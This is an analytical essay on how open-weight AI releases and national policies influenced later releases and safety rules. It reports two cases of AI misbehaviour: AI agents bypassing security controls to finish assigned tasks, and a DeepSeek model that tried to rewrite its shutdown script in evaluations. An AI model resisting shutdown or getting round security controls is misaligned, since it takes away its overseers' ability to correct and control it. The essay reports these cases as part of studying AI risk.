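Missing records can also make open models look more dangerous than they are. When investigators can't identify the model behind an attack, people who already distrust open weights may assume it was an open one. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, calls the known cases of AI hacking the tip of the iceberg, according to 방 (2026), in *크라우드스트라이크 "알려진 AI해킹 빙산 일각...6개 에이전트 추적*. This may be right, but nobody can check how many cases remain unknown. In the same interview, the company said that over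 six months its software had raised more alerts about AI agents bypassing security controls to complete their assigned tasks than about people. So even behaviour that clearly comes from an AI agent does not prove that an attack took place.

Investigators can still find some evidence of misuse without the developer's records. Malware may contain the name of the model it calls, as APT28's did, and a seized computer may still hold the weights. Casper and colleagues want better methods for tracing models and their outputs, and recommend staged release partly because it lets a developer watch how people use a model before publishing the weights. In the 25 October podcast, Brand said Moonshot would have about two weeks of exclusive access to Kimi K3.1 Pro before it published the weights. That gave the company some time to look for misuse, but an attacker who knew the publication date could have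 waited for the weights.

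## What earlier releases led developers and governments to do

Moonshot was already delaying the release of its weights before Z.ai's two-week delay in August 2026, so Z.ai's example can't have started the habit. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, puts about ten days between the launch of Kimi K3 in July and the date Moonshot had set for its weights. Moonshot's later wait of eleven days before it published Kimi K3.1 Pro was much the same.

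An earlier release supports the precedent argument only if it changed later decisions, not if it just came before them. The best evidence comes from decision-makers who explained their reasons and from companies that built on an earlier model.

When competing companies both release their weights, the first release may or may not have led to the second. A company may publish its weights because a rival's free model is taking its customers, or both may publish because neither has enough chips to serve its users.

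### GPT-2 and the first attempt at a norm

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version with 124 million. It feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It described the staged release as an experiment and hoped other laboratories would think harder about what they published.

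In August, before OpenAI released the full-size model, two graduate students from Brown University published their own copy, which had cost about $50,000 in computing. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model all at once. OpenAI's caution had delayed public access to a model of that size by about six months.

The idea of restricted access lasted longer. In 2022 Meta gave the weights of its largest language model, OPT-175B, only to researchers who applied for them, and it planned to do the same with LLaMA. OpenAI went further with GPT-3 in June 2020, offering the model only through an API, partly to earn money and partly so that it could respond to misuse. Releasing the full GPT-2 seven months earlier had not committed OpenAI to publishing its next model.

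### From the LLaMA leak to Llama 2

The leak of LLaMA's weights in early 2023 worried people because developers might conclude from it that restriction was pointless. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk. Six weeks later, Meta released Llama 2 for almost any commercial use.

Meta might well have published Llama 2 even without the leak. Zuckerberg later explained that Meta didn't earn its money by selling access to models and wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform. Both were true before the leak. The order of events still suggests that the leak made the release easier, because Meta had seen how many people wanted the model and had faced no penalty beyond a critical letter.

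Llama's effect on other developers is easier to establish. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that many Chinese laboratories initially built their models on Llama and its architecture. This is the cost-lowering mechanism Volokh describes, which doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.

Stanford HAI adds that China's best models did not rely on American ones for long. Llama probably made some Chinese releases happen sooner, but it is much harder to argue that they would never have happened without it.

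### How DeepSeek-R1 changed OpenAI's policy

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, on 20 January 2025. On 31 January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a public question-and-answer session that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed. OpenAI announced plans for an open-weight model in March and released gpt-oss in August.

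If OpenAI had been going to change its position at a random point in 2025 anyway, the chance of Altman saying so within eleven days of R1's release would have been about 3 per cent (11 ÷ 365). That figure overstates the case that R1 caused the change, because DeepSeek was so widely discussed that week that somebody was bound to ask him. The timing is better evidence that R1 prompted Altman's remark than that it prompted OpenAI's own release.

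In August, Altman told CNBC that without gpt-oss the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models, and that this was a factor in the decision to release it, though not the only one. This supports the precedent argument, which rarely has evidence of a decision-maker naming other companies' releases as a reason for publishing. But OpenAI was responding to competition, and did not claim that DeepSeek had shown open release to be safe. It tested gpt-oss under worst-case fine-tuning before publishing it, so the effect of R1 was one more release of a model that its developer had judged acceptable.

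R1 also changed minds in China. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued that closed models were better, but in February 2025 the company announced that it would publish the weights of its next Ernie models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) gives two reasons why Chinese start-ups publish their weights. The attention DeepSeek received showed them that an open release could help attract investors and staff. They also have too few chips to serve many users while training their next models, which would be true whatever DeepSeek had done.

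A third reason to publish weights is to attract foreign customers. Uren reports that Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in November 2025 that the company had to be open for people to use its models. A foreign customer who won't send data to a Chinese server may still run a Chinese model on their own computers. Any Chinese company that wants such customers has this incentive, even if it is the first to publish.

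OpenAI hoped that gpt-oss would set a second precedent. It had postponed the release in July 2025 for more safety tests, and Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would adopt their method. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. Almost a year later, Thinking Machines did test a version of Inkling fine-tuned to stop refusing requests before it released the model.

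A developer has a commercial reason to copy a competitor's release but not its worst-case testing. Publishing weights brings users and publicity, while the tests cost money and may produce unwelcome results.

### Companies that reversed course

Three of the largest publishers of open weights stopped releasing them and later started again, which suggests that one release does not commit a company to the next.

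| Company | Published | Then kept closed | Then published |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2, 2019 | GPT-3 and later models, from 2020 | gpt-oss, August 2025 |
| Mistral, a French developer | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | Mistral Large, February 2024 | Mistral Large 2, July 2024 |
| Meta | Llama models, 2023 to 2025 | Muse Spark, 2026 | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 |

Meta's reversal is the most telling because the company had argued so publicly for openness. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg called open-source AI "the path forward". A year later, he wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta then launched Muse Spark, the first model in its next family, without publishing the weights.

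Press reports in late 2025 also suggested a commercial motive, describing people at Meta as unhappy that DeepSeek had drawn on Llama's design. If so, releasing Llama made Meta less willing to publish, the opposite of what the protesters outside its office had feared. The existing Llama weights stayed public, but Meta was able to change its policy.

Meta's change did not reduce the supply of open models. By a Stanford estimate, 63 per cent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were already based on Chinese models. This fits the unilateralist's curse, in which one developer's restraint changes little while others keep publishing. It also limits what the table can show about the precedent argument, because a defender can say that Llama's influence had by then passed to companies that Meta didn't control.

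### Safety measures in 2026

Axios reports that when Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety tests, it acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after releasing the weights.

Over the next three months, several Chinese companies announced precautions of their own. Moonshot did more than delay Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also removed material on hacking from the training text and from the simulated tasks the model practised on, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures, so it failed about twice as many tasks. It still did better than its predecessor.

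In November Tencent, the company behind WeChat, introduced Hy4. It had limited the model's security training to defensive work, such as finding and repairing flaws, and promised to publish a safety report with the weights, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026). Alibaba also said it would reduce the hacking ability of its advanced models.

Moonshot and Tencent took a different approach from Z.ai, which had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws and then tested the result. They tried to keep attacking skills out of their models from the start. If GLM-5.3 influenced them, it may have done so as a warning. Two other events in October could explain their caution without it. Black October made AI-assisted hacking front-page news, and China's government proposed export controls on related technology.

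Neither October event can explain all of it. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro eight days after the government published its draft, and a developer has to remove text from the training data before training the model. Moonshot must have decided to do so earlier, whether because of its own worries, private advice from officials or the reaction to GLM-5.3.

Moonshot also said it would not publish weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, the principle allows the company to publish any model whose cyber capability does not exceed that of the best closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro met this condition even though it roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

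### DeepSeek's release tiers

DeepSeek's rules, published on 3 December 2026, are the most detailed yet from a Chinese company. In the 12-page summary, DeepSeek commits to open weights but lists conditions under which it would not publish a model. The rules cover four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. For each risk, DeepSeek places a model in one of three tiers (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*).

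| Tier | How the model compares in that field | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but behind the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, protective measures, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with the closed frontier or ahead of it | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin |

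The red lines describe unacceptable outcomes. DeepSeek takes them from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which covers where a model will run, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. Rating each field separately matters because a model that is average overall could still be the best open model for designing a virus.

DeepSeek approves hosted services and weight releases separately, so it may approve a model for one but not the other. Before publishing any model, it tests the model without the external safeguards that protect its own website, because those safeguards can affect the results. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that, in an evaluation DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the safeguards and 12 per cent with them.

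Testing a model without its external filters is a weaker check than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, because the model keeps its safety training. DeepSeek does not mention fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals in its published tiers.

The tiers also make the review a model needs depend on what has already been released. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking and the best closed one scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 68 is in L2 and needs a red-line analysis. If a competitor then publishes an open-weight model that scores 70, the DeepSeek model drops into L1 and needs only the ordinary assessment, even though its abilities haven't changed and the competitor may have done no testing.

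Like other rules based on marginal risk, this one lets small increases in risk add up. DeepSeek says it will record a release's contribution to the cumulative risk as well as its marginal contribution, but it doesn't say that a high cumulative risk would move a model out of L1.

Several people have pointed to gaps in the enforcement of DeepSeek's risk management policy. The company's ethics committee has at least seven members, from its management, safety, legal and other teams, and invites outside experts only when it sees a need. DeepSeek records the safety margin of an L3 model internally and does not promise to publish the analysis. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts that companies will always keep their safety promises when safety conflicts with profit.

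The policy's status is unclear. The document disappeared from DeepSeek's website on 4 December, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which described its contents from copies that readers had saved. The removal could mean a correction, a change of mind or something more trivial. Until DeepSeek applies the tiers to a new model, they are better evidence of what it was considering than of what it will do.

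Concordia AI seems to have done more to spread these ideas than any single release. It helped write the red lines that DeepSeek uses, tested DeepSeek's model in November, and wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai that same month. Competing developers can therefore pick up caution from one another, but here they did so through a shared adviser with written rules.

### American policy: monitoring, encouragement and an exemption

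Governments have drawn different conclusions from the same releases. None of the measures in the table bans open weights as a category.

| Measure | Treatment of open weights | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US NTIA report, July 2024 | Monitor the risks and do not restrict yet | Advice without legal force |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Encourage American open models | Statement of policy |
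| US testing before release, August 2026 | Exempts open models from US companies | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Fewer duties, except for the most powerful models | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| China's export controls, October 2026 | Exempts technology that is already public | Draft |

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reported on open weights under an order from President Joe Biden. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to gather evidence, watch for signs of growing danger and prepare to act. The report was not binding, and President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

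The NTIA therefore proposed allowing releases to continue and delaying restrictions until more was known. The government could still restrict later models, but not those published in the meantime.

The AI Action Plan replaced monitoring of open models with encouragement. It let developers choose between open and closed release, but said the government should support open models and that these could become worldwide standards in business and research. The Trump administration wanted those standards to be American. R1 probably influenced the plan, since Trump had called DeepSeek's success a wake-up call for American industry six months earlier. As with OpenAI, a Chinese release seems to have led Americans to favour more open releases because they feared losing influence.

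In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The rules that followed in August apply to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. They exempt open models from US companies, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal*).

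This is close to what the legal version of the precedent argument predicts. As Ramkumar describes it, the exemption applies only to open American models and has no upper limit on capability. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 within two weeks. An American company would not have had to submit an equally capable open model for testing, though a company with a closed one might have. Neither the release thesis nor the capability thesis supports treating the open model more leniently.

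Political pressure may also have contributed to the exemption. The open letter against restricting open weights was published in July, and its signatories included Nvidia, whose open models the exemption covers. The letter came before the exemption but didn't necessarily cause it. The administration also wanted to compete with China and avoid slowing American companies down, and it had supported open models for a year.

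Outsiders can't check the framework's details. In August the White House had no plans to publish it, Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. In October Conner (2026) was still asking, in *The Many Open Questions*, which models it covered.

### American moves against Chinese models

The US government has been much less friendly to open weights from China. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", along with the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. An Axios source quoted by Uren said that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies lobbied the administration to ban open-weight models.

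The officials' stated complaint was about copying American technology, not publishing the result, so it would also have applied to a closed Chinese model trained in the same way. Listing Moonshot could make it harder for the company to obtain chips for its next model, but it would not remove Kimi K3 from anyone's computer. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work after weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints.

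Uren opposes a complete ban on foreign open models because American companies have good uses for them, including the defence of Hugging Face. This is an example of the dependence route of the precedent argument, since an American company's reliance on GLM-5.2 in an emergency became a reason not to forbid the next model.

### The European Union's limit

The EU's AI Act lets developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence skip some of the technical documents that others must prepare. They must still respect copyright law and summarise their training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

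A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations. That is nearly four times the threshold, so the model would be presumed too powerful for the exemption even if its licence qualified.

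Earlier releases helped to produce the exemption. In July 2023, while legislators were still negotiating, Hugging Face, GitHub, EleutherAI and others published a joint paper asking them to protect open-source developers. These organisations hosted or made open models, and they had influence partly because many people already used them. The legislators accepted the argument for weak models but specified where it stopped applying, so later open models would not all get the same protection. People who worry about slippery slopes often assume that busy officials won't set such limits.

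Training computation is only a rough measure of danger, though. A model could gain a dangerous ability through post-training, as GLM-5.3 did, with little extra computation. The Act lets the European Commission designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but only if somebody notices the danger first.

Enforcement is also harder once weights are public. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this will not reach private copies, so the power to recall is most useful as a threat before release. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) treats open weights as a challenge to the usual ways of regulating technology.

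### China's draft controls

China's government could have stopped its companies from publishing weights, as Webster points out, so it evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Its support for openness predates these models. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping used the phrase "open source and openness", which goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, published before GPT-2 and the first Llama. He also called for security and control in that speech.

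China's draft export controls of October 2026 would move its policy towards tighter control. They cover 23 AI technologies and would ban exports of tools that use AI to create malware and restrict tools that find software flaws. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simpler licensing for other open-source exports.

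An exemption for models that are already public reflects the fact that nobody can recall them. It doesn't automatically cover the next model, so GLM-5.3 could stay available even if the government refused a licence for a stronger successor. A company that expects strict final rules may still have a reason to publish before they take effect. The government has limited this by requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. The draft rules were not yet final in early December.

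### Rules tied to the best open model

Some rules go further than exempting published weights. They also relax the treatment of closed models once a better open one exists.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one. The department reasoned that nobody would smuggle a model when a better one was free. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

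A similar provision survives in Europe. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act calls for developers to protect the weights of powerful models from theft, but not if an open-weight model is more capable. A developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) adopts the same limit and commits the developer to measures such as encrypting unreleased weights only for models at least as capable as some open-weight model on the market.

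When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, every closed model weaker than it became a less valuable target for thieves, so the developers of those models could spend less on guarding them. Cases like this show most clearly how a release changed what other developers had to do, because the effect didn't depend on imitation, lobbying or a shift in public opinion.

That is sensible if the open model is better at everything. But a company might have a closed model that is worse than Kimi overall but much better at virology. A comparison of overall ability would let the company relax its security, and a thief could then obtain knowledge that no open model contains. Unlike a rule that refers to "the best open-weight model" without naming the field, DeepSeek's field-by-field comparison would reveal the closed model's advantage in virology.
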